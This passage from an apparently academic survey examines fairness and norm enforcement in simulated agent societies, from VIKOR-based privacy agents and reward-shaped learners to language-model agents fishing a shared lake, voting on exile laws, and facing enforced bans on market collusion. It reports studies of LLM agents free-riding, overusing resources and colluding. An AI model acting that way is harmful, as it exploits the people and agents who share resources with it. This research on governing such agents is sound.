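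Procedural justice is the least neglected of the three. Pitt and Mertzani list participation and voting under "natural justice", sanctions and appeals under "retributive justice", and information and justification under "interactional justice". Pitt and Diaconescu (2017) propose a process for interactional justice in *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*. But a coded procedure may still be unjust. In the formal version of Ostrom's principles, the head who imposes a sanction also decides the appeal against it. This breaks the Roman maxim, cited by Pitt and colleagues in their 2013 article, that nobody should be a judge in their own case. Assigning appeals to another member would be a small change to the rules.

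Corrective justice has had less attention. A simulated member who takes too much loses access to the pool for a few steps, but does not repay those who went short. The rejected applicants in the mortgage case get nothing either. Singh's notation could express a debt to them as a commitment to compensate. It is difficult to decide who suffered a loss and how much, because that requires judging what would have happened otherwise.

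Relational justice is the hardest to put into a formula. Suppose Harold's utility is 3 whether he holds a veto over posts about him or Frank's agent happens to be considerate. The sum, the minimum, the product and the Gini index are the same in both cases. But without the veto, Harold's privacy depends on Frank's goodwill and the settings of someone else's phone. A specification of the norms would record this difference, because only the veto gives Harold a power he can use.

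## Simulated societies of programmed and learning agents

The battery policies came with a figure for what each neighbour would get. In a running system nobody knows those figures in advance, because a person's share depends on what many agents do over time. Researchers therefore build a small artificial society in software, run it for thousands of steps and measure how its members fare. Some agents are programmed to follow a fixed decision procedure. Others use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive numerical rewards and gradually favour the actions that earned more. Elessar, the framework behind Gimli, is designed for programmed agents, and RAWL·E, which rewards agents for helping the worst-off, is designed for learning agents. In both cases, researchers built a concern for fairness into each agent and then measured whether the society became fairer.

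### How Gimli reaches its decision

An Elessar agent uses VIKOR, a general method for decisions with several criteria that ranks options by how close they come to an ideal. The Times Square example compares three options on eight criteria, which are the four values Frank holds and the four Harold holds. Ajmeri and colleagues give each value a weight and score each option by how far it promotes that value.

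| Value | Weight | Share with all | Share with common friends | Share with Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frank's recognition | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frank's security | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Frank's privacy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harold's privacy | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Harold's pleasure, recognition and security | 1 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

For each value, the agent finds the best and the worst score on offer. It then works out the option's regret, meaning the weighted share of that range which the option gives up:

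regret = weight × (best − score) / (best − worst).

Sharing with common friends gives Frank half the pleasure he could have had, so the regret is 2 × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0) = 1. When all options score the same, as they do for Frank's privacy, the regret is 0.

The agent then summarises each option in two numbers. S is the sum of the regrets, so a low S means the option does well on the eight values overall. R is the largest single regret, so a low R means the option does not do badly on any one value.

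| Regret for | Share with all | Share with common friends | Share with Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's recognition | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's security | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harold's privacy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| S (sum) | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| R (largest) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Q (combined) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

To get Q, the agent puts S and R on a scale from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, and takes a weighted average:

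Q = k × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − k) × (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R).

Ajmeri and colleagues set k to 0.5, so S and R count equally. The Q for sharing with Grace is 0.5 × (5 − 4.5) / (6 − 4.5) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.17. This is the lowest Q, so Gimli shares only with her.

A last step handles close results. The agent takes the option with the lowest Q if that option leads by at least a threshold h, or if it also ranks first on both S and R. Otherwise the agent may take any option whose Q is within h of the lowest. The threshold represents the user's attitude to risk. For example, sharing with Grace leads by 0.33 but ranks second on S, so if the user's threshold were 0.4, Gimli might share with everyone instead.

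The example is sensitive to its inputs. The recalculations below use the paper's figures but do not appear in it. If the designers raise k above 0.75, to give more weight to the total, Gimli shares with everyone. The scores matter even more than k. Harold's privacy gets 0 whether Gimli shares with common friends or with the whole world, although Harold prohibited only public sharing. If the score for common friends were 0.75, halfway up the range, sharing with them would have the lowest S and tie for the lowest R, and it would win outright.

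### The same figures with people as the unit

Ajmeri and colleagues describe R as the worst regret of any individual and rely on it to make the decision fair, but they calculate it as the largest regret for any single value. When Gimli shares with Grace alone, Frank loses pleasure, recognition and security, but R includes only the largest of these three losses. In another recalculation that is not in the paper, adding up each person's regrets before taking the largest gives a different result.

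| Regret for | Share with all | Share with common friends | Share with Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Harold | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| R (largest) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Q (combined) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Frank now has the largest regret, so Gimli shares with everyone, although Harold prohibited it. This doesn't prove that Gimli ought to post the picture. Frank's regret is larger than Harold's only because the weights on the values at stake add up to 5 for Frank and 4 for Harold. If the agent rescales the regrets so that each man's worst option gives him a regret of 1, every option gives someone a regret of 1, and the agent has to choose by total regret. Sharing with Grace is again the best option, with a total of 1.0 against 1.1 for the next best.

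The same eight rows of preferences support either answer, depending on the unit and scale the designers choose. Counting people seems better for an agent meant to be fair, since fairness is owed to Frank and Harold, not to their values.

Minimising the largest regret also differs from maximin, though Ajmeri and colleagues link the two. Regret measures how far people fall short of their own best option, not how badly off they are. Suppose the first option gives Frank 10 and Harold 1, and the second gives Frank 6 and Harold 2. Maximin favours the second, because the worst-off person gets 2 instead of 1. An agent that minimises the largest unweighted regret favours the first, because Harold then falls only 1 short of his best option, whereas under the second Frank falls 4 short of his.

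### 580 simulated phone users

Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men, to test the method beyond a single uncle and nephew. The students answered questions about their attitude to privacy, then chose a sharing policy for eight situations with various companions, including studying in a library, being stuck in a hurricane, visiting a bar with a fake ID and visiting a drug rehabilitation centre. In a second round, they also learned which values each choice would promote or demote.

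The researchers took preferred policies from the survey but chose the numerical scores themselves. For instance, a student who wanted to tell nobody about attending a conference with co-workers gets a privacy score of 1 if the agent tells nobody and 0.5 if it tells only those co-workers. A simulated user's experience is the weighted sum of such scores.

The simulated society has 580 agents, ten for each student, in a network of co-workers, friends, relatives and strangers. At each step, every agent moves to a random place and chooses a policy for the people there. Ajmeri and colleagues ran each setting three times for 2,000 steps and compared Elessar with three simpler strategies. The first follows only the phone owner's preferences, which they describe as current practice on social networks. The second picks the most restrictive policy that anyone present prefers, and the third picks the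 policy that most people present prefer.

| Strategy | Mean experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Owner's preferences only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive policy | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority vote | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

"Worst experience" is the lowest value any user gets in a single interaction, averaged over the run. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over 100 steps, so 0.279 corresponds to a gap of about 3.6 and 0.218 to a gap of about 4.6. Elessar leads on all three measures, and Ajmeri and colleagues report large effects.

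The most restrictive policy did poorly, even though many designers would regard sharing nothing as the safe default. Some students wanted everyone to know where they were in the hurricane, and a phone that shares nothing does not help them. An agent can therefore harm the worst-off by protecting a value that someone else holds.

Ajmeri and colleagues also built three societies in which the prevailing attitude to privacy was cautious, case-by-case and casual, respectively. Elessar had the best worst case and the highest fairness in each. In the casual society, majority voting had a slightly higher mean experience than Elessar, 1.387 to 1.383. The paper's closing discussion places this result in the cautious society, but its table shows Elessar ahead there, 1.253 to 1.200.

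Part of Elessar's success follows from its design. Its agents minimise a mixture of total and largest regret, using the same kind of preference scores that later measure the outcome, so it would be surprising if they did worse on the worst case than agents that ignore it. They also achieve a higher mean utility than agents that use majority voting. Ajmeri and colleagues treat majority voting as the strategy that maximises utility, but it ignores how strongly people feel. An agent that chose the policy with the highest total utility in every interaction would have had the highest mean, because in this simulation one interaction has no effect on the next. Without such an agent in the comparison, we can't tell how much total welfare Elessar gives up to protect the worst-off. A plain maximin agent would also have been a useful baseline, to show whether VIKOR adds anything.

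### Agents that learn to throw berries

Elessar agents never change how they make decisions. Woodgate and colleagues built the RAWL·E agent from three modules to study which habits spread among agents that learn.

The interaction module chooses actions with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. The ethics module supplies a fixed reward or penalty, 0.4 in the experiments, for raising or lowering the society's minimum. Woodgate and colleagues call this a self-directed sanction and compare it to the happiness people feel when they help others, or to guilt.

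The norms module keeps a record of the agent's behaviour as pairs of a condition and an action, such as "if no berries, then move". Each pair has a fitness,

fitness = number of uses × reward × λ^age,

where λ is a decay rate that makes old habits fade. When the record gets too long, the module deletes the least fit pairs. Once 90% of the agents share a pair, the module enters it as a norm in a record common to the whole society. The threshold is a convention from earlier research on norm emergence. In a society of four agents, it means that all four must share the habit, since three would be only 75%.

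These are descriptive norms. In the published algorithms, the interaction module does not use the record to choose an action, and no agent reacts when another keeps its berries. "If high health, then throw" therefore describes what four networks have learned under the same rewards, and it would disappear if the designers removed the bonus and retrained the agents.

The paper gives two versions of the penalty. Under the equation that defines the ethics module, an agent loses 0.4 when the lowest well-being falls and nothing when it stays the same. Under the description of the experiment, an agent loses 0.4 when it could have raised the lowest well-being but chose to do something else. The equation discourages agents from making the worst-off worse off, while the description gives them a duty to help whenever possible. The equation can also penalise an agent for a decline it could not have prevented,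 because everyone gets hungrier over time.

### Results from the allotment

In the allotment scenario, four agents live on a 16-by-4 grid. Each can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. An agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and it loses health at every step. Woodgate and colleagues compared a society of RAWL·E agents with one of ordinary learners that also earn a reward for throwing berries but have no ethics module. They tested each society in 2,000 episodes of at most 50 steps. An agent's well-being is the time it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries.

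| Measure | Ordinary learners | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The text gives the ordinary learners' total well-being as 20.60, but that is the RAWL·E society's figure for berries eaten. The table's figure of 51.50 is almost certainly correct, because it fits the effect size that Woodgate and colleagues report.

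Inequality halved and the worst-off agent's well-being rose by half, but RAWL·E societies survived less than one step longer on average, an effect the paper classes as negligible. Neither the total number of berries eaten nor the smallest number eaten by any agent differed significantly between the two societies. Since well-being includes berries in the bag, the improvement probably came mostly from food the agents had not yet eaten. A reserve still benefits an agent by protecting it against a bad harvest, but 50 steps may be too short to show whether the reserve keeps any agents alive.

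In a second scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. The effects are in the same direction as in the first scenario but mostly weaker. The Gini index falls from 0.12 to 0.07, and the lowest well-being rises from 5.81 to 7.69.

The rewards explain much of this. An ordinary learner earns 1 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. Woodgate and colleagues lowered the RAWL·E agents' reward for eating and for finding berries to 0.8, so that the bonus would not simply raise their total reward. A RAWL·E agent that throws a berry to the worst-off member earns 0.5 plus the bonus of 0.4, an immediate reward of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for eating. As these rewards would suggest, RAWL·E agents throw more. In the allotment, they used their cooperative norms about 42 times on average, compared with 26 for the ordinary learners.

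The comparison also changes two things at once, since RAWL·E agents have an ethics module and a weaker incentive to eat. A third society with the lower rewards but no ethics module would show how much each contributes. The higher fitness of cooperative norms among RAWL·E agents is even less informative, because the fitness formula includes the reward, which includes the bonus.

The printed settings cannot be the ones that produced these results. An agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 at each step has 4.5 left after 50 steps even if it eats nothing. No agent could starve within an episode, yet in the survival figures some societies died out before the end. Woodgate and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can check which health settings and version of the penalty the experiments used.

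### Well-informed agents among their own kind

Each design has something the other lacks. Elessar starts from people's stated preferences, and its agents have to respect several values at once. But past interactions don't affect later ones, so Harold can't avoid Frank after a bad experience, and no user learns to distrust an app. In RAWL·E, an agent's actions change what it and others can do later, so habits can form. But its agents don't represent actual people, and a single number stands for everything that matters to them.

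Both studies give their agents information that real agents would rarely have. An Elessar agent is given each companion's score for every option, and a RAWL·E agent has access to the well-being of everyone on the grid. In real use, Gimli would have to infer Harold's preferences from a few remarks, and it may have the least data about the people it most needs to protect. If the inputs are wrong, a fair rule can favour people who are good at making their wishes known.

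It can also favour people who exaggerate. If Frank raises the weight on his pleasure from 2 to 4, the same as Harold's weight on privacy, all three options tie on R, and sharing with everyone wins because it has the lowest S. Elessar uses a fixed scale for the weights, so Frank can't enter 400, but he can still always enter the maximum. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones. They consider this partly unavoidable and suggest sanctions and guilt as remedies for later study.

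RAWL·E agents are open to exploitation too. If one of the four agents never threw a berry, the other three would still receive a reward of 0.9 for feeding it whenever it was the worst-off. It could stop gathering food and live on their help. The experiments can't show how much damage this would do, because each simulated society contains only one type of agent. Like the formulas for the battery, the reward doesn't depend on why somebody is badly off. Treating a lazy agent differently from one with a barren plot would require agents that respond to each other's conduct.

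### Learning to punish

Self-directed sanctions cannot restrain an agent whose designer left them out. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn to punish one another. The details and figures here come from an earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020).

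Eight agents at a time, from a population of twelve, gather berries of 24 colours on a grid. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is very hard to learn which one was poisonous. The agents see only the coloured squares around them and must learn everything else, including how to move.

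Each agent can fire a beam, losing 20 points when it does so and taking 35 from any agent it hits. In some populations the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats it appears to the others in a different colour, and anyone who then hits it receives 35 points, a net gain of 15. In other populations a harmless berry is also taboo. Köster and colleagues call this extra taboo a "silly rule", a term from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which showed in a formal model that groups with more such rules do better if the rules impose no burden.

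Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Where a taboo existed, the agents learned in a fixed order. They first stopped hitting innocent agents, which loses points for both sides, then became good at hitting offenders, and only then learned to leave the taboo berries alone. This order fits the inequality for fines. A forbidden berry brings at most 4 points and being hit loses 35, so agents do better by obeying once offenders face more than about an 11% chance of punishment. The chance is too low until the other agents have learned to hit offenders.

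Surprisingly, populations with both the useful and the useless taboo avoided the poison more successfully throughout training than those with only the useful one. Once they had learned to punish only offenders, they also continued to do so, whereas some populations with a single taboo went back to punishing innocent agents. Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra taboo gives agents more practice at recognising and punishing offences, and that this skill carries over to the useful one.

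The extra taboo benefited the group as a whole only temporarily. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and populations with the extra taboo earned clearly more in the third and fourth, but not by the end. Every correct punishment reduces the group's total by 20 points, so it benefits the group only if it prevents about seven poisoned meals, each of which loses 3 points. Punishing someone for eating a harmless berry doesn't directly prevent any poisoned meals. The advantage tended to be larger when poison was harder to identify, with more colours or a longer delay, though not consistently.

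This finding supports evaluating norms as a system, since the worth of one norm can depend on which others are in force. A designer who scored each norm separately for the value it promotes would give the harmless-berry taboo a zero and delete it, and the agents would then take longer to learn the norm against poison. The finding doesn't justify pointless rules in general, because the designers of a real system could give agents practice in other ways, such as training them on simulated violations before anyone depends on them.

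Köster and colleagues note that their agents did not invent the taboos, because the environment determined which berries would mark the eater. The environment also rewarded enforcement, giving an agent 15 points for each correct hit. In most human groups, by contrast, the person who confronts an offender bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit, so each member would prefer to leave the job to someone else. The experiment shows that agents can learn how to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for it, but not who would enforce one at a personal loss.

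### Several principles in one agent

*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) introduces PriENE agents, which have several ethical principles where RAWL·E agents have one. A PriENE agent pursues its own rewards through ordinary learning, which Woodgate and Ajmeri count as egoism. After each action, it also sanctions itself under each of three further principles. The utilitarian sanction depends on whether total utility rose or fell, the maximin sanction on whether the lowest utility rose or fell, and the egalitarian sanction on whether people moved closer to the average. The agent adds the mean of the three sanctions to its reward.

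Suppose the sanction is 1 for an improvement and −1 for a deterioration, and an action moves John, Joseph and Mary from battery policy D, where they have 4 each, to policy C, where they have 9, 7 and 4. The total rises, the minimum stays the same and the distance from equality grows, so the sanctions are 1, 0 and −1, with a mean of 0. The agent gets no ethical encouragement for an action that benefits two people and harms nobody, because the egalitarian sanction cancels the utilitarian one.

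Woodgate and Ajmeri mention other ways to combine the sanctions, such as penalising the agent whenever any principle gives a negative sanction. Under that rule the agent would be penalised for moving to C, which amounts to levelling down. Taking the most common sanction gives no answer here, because all three differ. Each sanction also ignores the size of a change, as in RAWL·E, so a trivial improvement by one standard can offset a serious harm by another.

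They tested five societies in another berry world, where each agent can collect berries of only one colour and some colours are more plentiful. They ran 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps and describe the results as preliminary.

| Society | Gini index | Fewest berries | Total berries | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
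| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

PriENE has the lowest inequality and the longest episodes, both by tiny margins over the next-best society. It comes second on the other two measures, behind egalitarian agents on the minimum and maximin agents on the total. Woodgate and Ajmeri correctly point out that it beats maximin on the minimum and utilitarianism on the total, but it is better described as a good compromise. Its total is nearly the highest and its minimum is well above that of three of the other societies, which may be more useful to a designer than first place on one measure. The differences of less than 1% are not worth interpreting without any report of how much the results varied.

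The results for the single principles matter more for judging RAWL·E. Maximin is meant to raise the minimum, but maximin agents raised it by only 0.03 berries over egoists, and egalitarian agents raised it far more. One likely reason is that the minimum changes only when something happens to the worst-off agent, so a maximin agent gets feedback on few of its actions. An egalitarian agent has much more to learn from, because the distance from equality changes whenever anybody gains or loses. RAWL·E's effect on the smallest number of berries eaten was also too small to be significant. Rewarding agents for a principle evidently does not guarantee that they will advance it, and designers may sometimes protect the worst-off better by rewarding something else.

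Combining principles does not settle whose principles to include. Woodgate acknowledges that people reasonably disagree about morality and that an agent with one built-in doctrine may impose it on people who reject it. An equal average of three doctrines is itself a doctrine, so an agent could impose it in the same way. She plans to study how context should affect the choice of principles and to include stakeholders' beliefs and preferences. She accepts that berry worlds are too abstract to establish how the methods would work in practice.

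Another drawback of adding everything up in one reward is that enough berries can compensate for breaking any norm. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld et al., 2025) avoids this with multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns about several goals separately. Each norm is a separate objective, and designers can rank the norms and change them later. The method provides formal guarantees that the agent keeps violations to a minimum. The method suits norms that must not be broken for convenience, such as Harold's prohibition, but designers must decide in advance which norm takes priority when two conflict.

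Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, apply the same kind of learning to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The agents learn about their own payoff and about fairness as separate objectives, and a coefficient called fairness pressure sets the balance between them. More pressure led to fairer outcomes, as the researchers had expected. Like the berry experiments, this study shows how agents behave once somebody has given them a reason to be fair, but not where that reason would come from in a society whose designers don't supply it.

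Better measures might make such experiments more informative. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) write in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that researchers mostly measure how many agents comply with a norm or the resources used for enforcement. Neither measure shows whether members comply because they share the values behind a norm or because they fear sanctions. The paper proposes indices of how far norms and values diverge for single members, for groups and for the whole system. It also calls for simulations to estimate how much divergence leads people to abandon a norm or demand a new one. The useless taboo would be a good test for any such index. It doesn't directly promote anyone's values, so an index that scores each norm separately would count it as misaligned, even at the stage of training when it made the group better off.

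## Simulated societies of language-model agents

Language-model agents work from text, unlike agents in berry worlds, which learn from rewards that their designers set. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of writing to predict how a text continues. It becomes an agent when other software describes a situation to it, prompts it for an action and carries out that action. Researchers can then state a norm in an ordinary sentence, and agents can question it, propose a different one or argue about whether somebody broke it.

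Results from simulated societies of language-model agents are harder to explain because the model gets its tendencies from training, and the training text probably includes much of what people have written about overfishing, free-riding and Ostrom's principles. If a society of such agents cooperates, the cause may be its institutions or the underlying model. Researchers can separate the two by running one model under several institutions and several models under one institution.

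### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish in one lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, the simulator announces every catch, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. With h tons in the lake, a total catch of x leaves next month's stock no smaller when

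2(h − x) ≥ h,

so the group can safely take half of what is there. A full lake yields 50 tons a month, or ten for each agent, and a run succeeds if the fish last 12 months.

Piatti and colleagues also ran the scenario with shepherds on a pasture and factories on a river, keeping the arithmetic the same. They tested 15 models, five times in each setting. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the three settings.

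| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Mean months survived | Equality of catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 94.4 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 93.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 91.0 |

The equality score is 100 when the Gini index is 0. Claude-3 Haiku scores 91, although its agents used up the resource in a month, because they took nearly equal shares of it.

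Conversation, the only institution in GovSim, reduced overuse. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had succeeded in more than a tenth of runs, overuse rose by 22%. Models choosing a catch in isolation picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The weaker models could also talk but still failed, so conversation helped only models capable of using it.

It also gave little protection against a selfish member. Four GPT-4o agents settled into a routine for three months, then were joined by a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of successful runs fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7. The agents could sanction each other only with words, and in the ordinary runs only about 1% of their remarks excused or punished anyone's conduct.

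Piatti and colleagues then tested universalization, the moral idea of considering what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Runs lasted four months longer on average. The sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models calculated badly, so this information, rather than moral reasoning, may explain the improvement. A control group that received only the number would separate the two explanations.

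These models are now old, but *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with eight of them and added others. The same models passed and failed as before. Of the added models, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fishery for all 12 months and GPT-4o-mini for only one.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every run, but groups with a majority of GPT-4o-mini agents collapsed almost immediately. Since agents fish before they first speak, a greedy majority can empty most of the lake before any agent objects. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can teach weak ones restraint. The transcripts support this conclusion better than the outcomes do. Groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents always survived, but groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents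 and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average.

### Agents that write their own laws

GovSim's agents could make promises but not binding rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents make binding rules. It uses eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, although five are their makers' smaller versions. Each of the five agents in a game now needs seven units of fish per round, and leaves permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that.

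Any agent can propose a law, written as a short computer program. A law might cap catches, fine offenders, move savings between members or exile someone. The simulator tests the law on a copy of the society and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round. Rehm compared societies with and without this power on three lakes, with 40 runs in each condition.

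| Lake | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

A run counts as a success if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves. Lawmaking seems to help on the plentiful lake, but the evidence is weak. If laws had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after Rehm's correction for making six comparisons. Both figures depend on treating runs of the same model as separate pieces of evidence. Counted by model, five improved with lawmaking, one got worse and two did not change. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time.

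Rehm tried three changes on the lake that was too small. Letting the models reason at length before acting raised success from 2.5% to 27.5%, and giving the society a treasury of 100 units had the same effect. Adding a dictator who could enact laws without a vote raised success to 15%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

The treasury and extended reasoning each had a success rate of 27.5%, but the successful societies were very different. In ten of the eleven successes with a treasury, all five members survived. All eleven successes with extended reasoning involved removing members, which the measure permits because an exile doesn't count as starving. Based on Rehm's average number of survivors, those eleven societies had at most three members left on average, although a full lake would still have fed four. The single success without any of these changes had exiled four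 of its five members. A designer who looked only at the success rate would rate the treasury and the exiles equally, because it leaves out exiled members.

### What voters saw on the ballot

The agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it. Of their 2,171 proposals across the three lakes, 16.9% were laws whose preview named somebody to be removed. Of these laws, 1.6% passed, compared with 35.4% of catch caps. A few exile laws depended on a condition that had not yet been met, such as a low fish stock, so their previews showed nobody leaving. These laws passed more often.

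To find out why, Rehm took one such law and changed only when it would take effect and what it would do. Eight models then voted on the versions in identical situations. The law passed 8.3% of the time when the preview named a member who would be removed immediately, and 54.7% when the removal would come later. When voters saw the full program, 80% of their explanations of the deferred law mentioned the removal. They still approved it far more often than the immediate one, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

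This is strong evidence that an institution can change the outcome while the model stays the same, and the effect had the same direction in seven of the eight models. The evidence is weaker that voters were reacting only to how the choice was presented. A law that removes somebody if the stock falls may never remove anybody, so approving it is milder than exiling a member today.

The deferred ballot also resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance in one respect. When the ballot did not identify who would be removed, agents approved their own removal about as often as a peer's. When Rehm added a line naming the agent who would be removed, approval fell by 38.6 percentage points if that agent was the voter and by 5.5 if it was another agent. Designers who want impartial votes on a harsh rule could therefore hold the vote before anyone knows whom the rule will affect.

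Wording had an even larger effect. On the lake that was too small, agents accepted their own immediate removal 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about acting in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. In every version of the ballot, more than 90% of voters reported an ethical concern, so asking such an agent whether it sees a moral problem does little to predict its vote.

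### Joining a group that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether language-model agents will pay to enforce a norm. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens, chooses a group and decides how many tokens to put into that group's pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the group's members.

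In one of the two groups, members also have 20 tokens for sanctions. Spending one token on a reward gives another member one token, and spending one on punishment takes three from another member. Suppose all seven agents are in this group and six contribute everything. The seventh gains 20 − (1.6 × 20)/7 = 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. It loses 18 if each of the others spends one token on punishing it, which is enough to deter it. But each of them would be slightly better off leaving the punishment to someone else.

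The table compares five models with the human experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based the game.

| Players | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 |
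| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

All the models faced the same two institutions, so the differences in their behavior come from the models. Access to sanctions was not enough to ensure high contributions, since o3-mini agents always chose the group with sanctions but contributed little more than half their tokens. We can't tell from this experiment how much the sanctions helped, because agents picked their own groups, and those inclined to contribute may also be inclined to join a group with rewards. Assigning agents to groups at random would solve this.

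Llama agents contributed about as much as people did but relied on rewards, whereas people mostly punished. Rewards only transfer tokens, but each punishment destroys four, including the one spent to impose it. With the same contributions but no punishment, each Llama agent would have earned about 51 tokens a round, but the actual average was 46.8. GPT-4o agents contributed less, hardly punished, and earned 48.1.

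Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models built for step-by-step reasoning cooperate less than ordinary models. Agents running o1-mini explained that contributing nothing maximises their own payoff. The pattern may not extend to later models or other games. Two of the five reasoning configurations had only one run each, and the ordinary and reasoning models differ in many ways besides reasoning. Rehm made a better-controlled comparison by switching extended reasoning on and off in the same models. Extended reasoning helped those groups survive, though in a way that harmed exiled members.

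### Banning collusion with and without enforcement

The players imposed the sanctions in that game. *Institutional AI* instead puts enforcement in software outside the agents, and tests it on collusion in a Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and the total quantity determines the price. Firms can collude by dividing the products between them.

*Institutional AI* uses market concentration and specialisation to sort outcomes into tiers of collusion, so it does not need to find an explicit agreement in the agents' messages. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. If two firms each sell half of all the apples and half of all the pears, the measure is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for each fruit. If they divide the markets so that one sells all the apples and the other all the pears, it rises to 1 for each fruit, and both firms can charge monopoly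 prices.

The experiment compares three regimes. The first has no governance. The second, called "constitutional", adds a prohibition to the agents' prompts. The third, called "institutional", publishes the rules as a graph, enforces them while the market runs and records events in a log that nobody can alter. The institutional regime reduced collusion compared with both of the others.

This result is clearer evidence of the institution's effect than the public goods game, because the regimes differ while the market stays the same. It also fits the deterrence inequality, since a prohibition that nobody enforces carries an expected fine of zero. But the institutional regime differs from the written ban in several ways at once. Publishing the rules may have helped firms coordinate on lawful behaviour even without the threat of a sanction. Researchers could test this by running the published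 rules without enforcement, and enforcement without publication.

An enforcer outside the market also spares the agents from having to punish one another, but enforcement then depends on whoever writes the rules and the measures. A firm that can grow apples more cheaply than others may specialise in them without colluding, so a measure that ignores differences in production costs could lead to a sanction against an innocent firm.

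### Customers with better and worse agents

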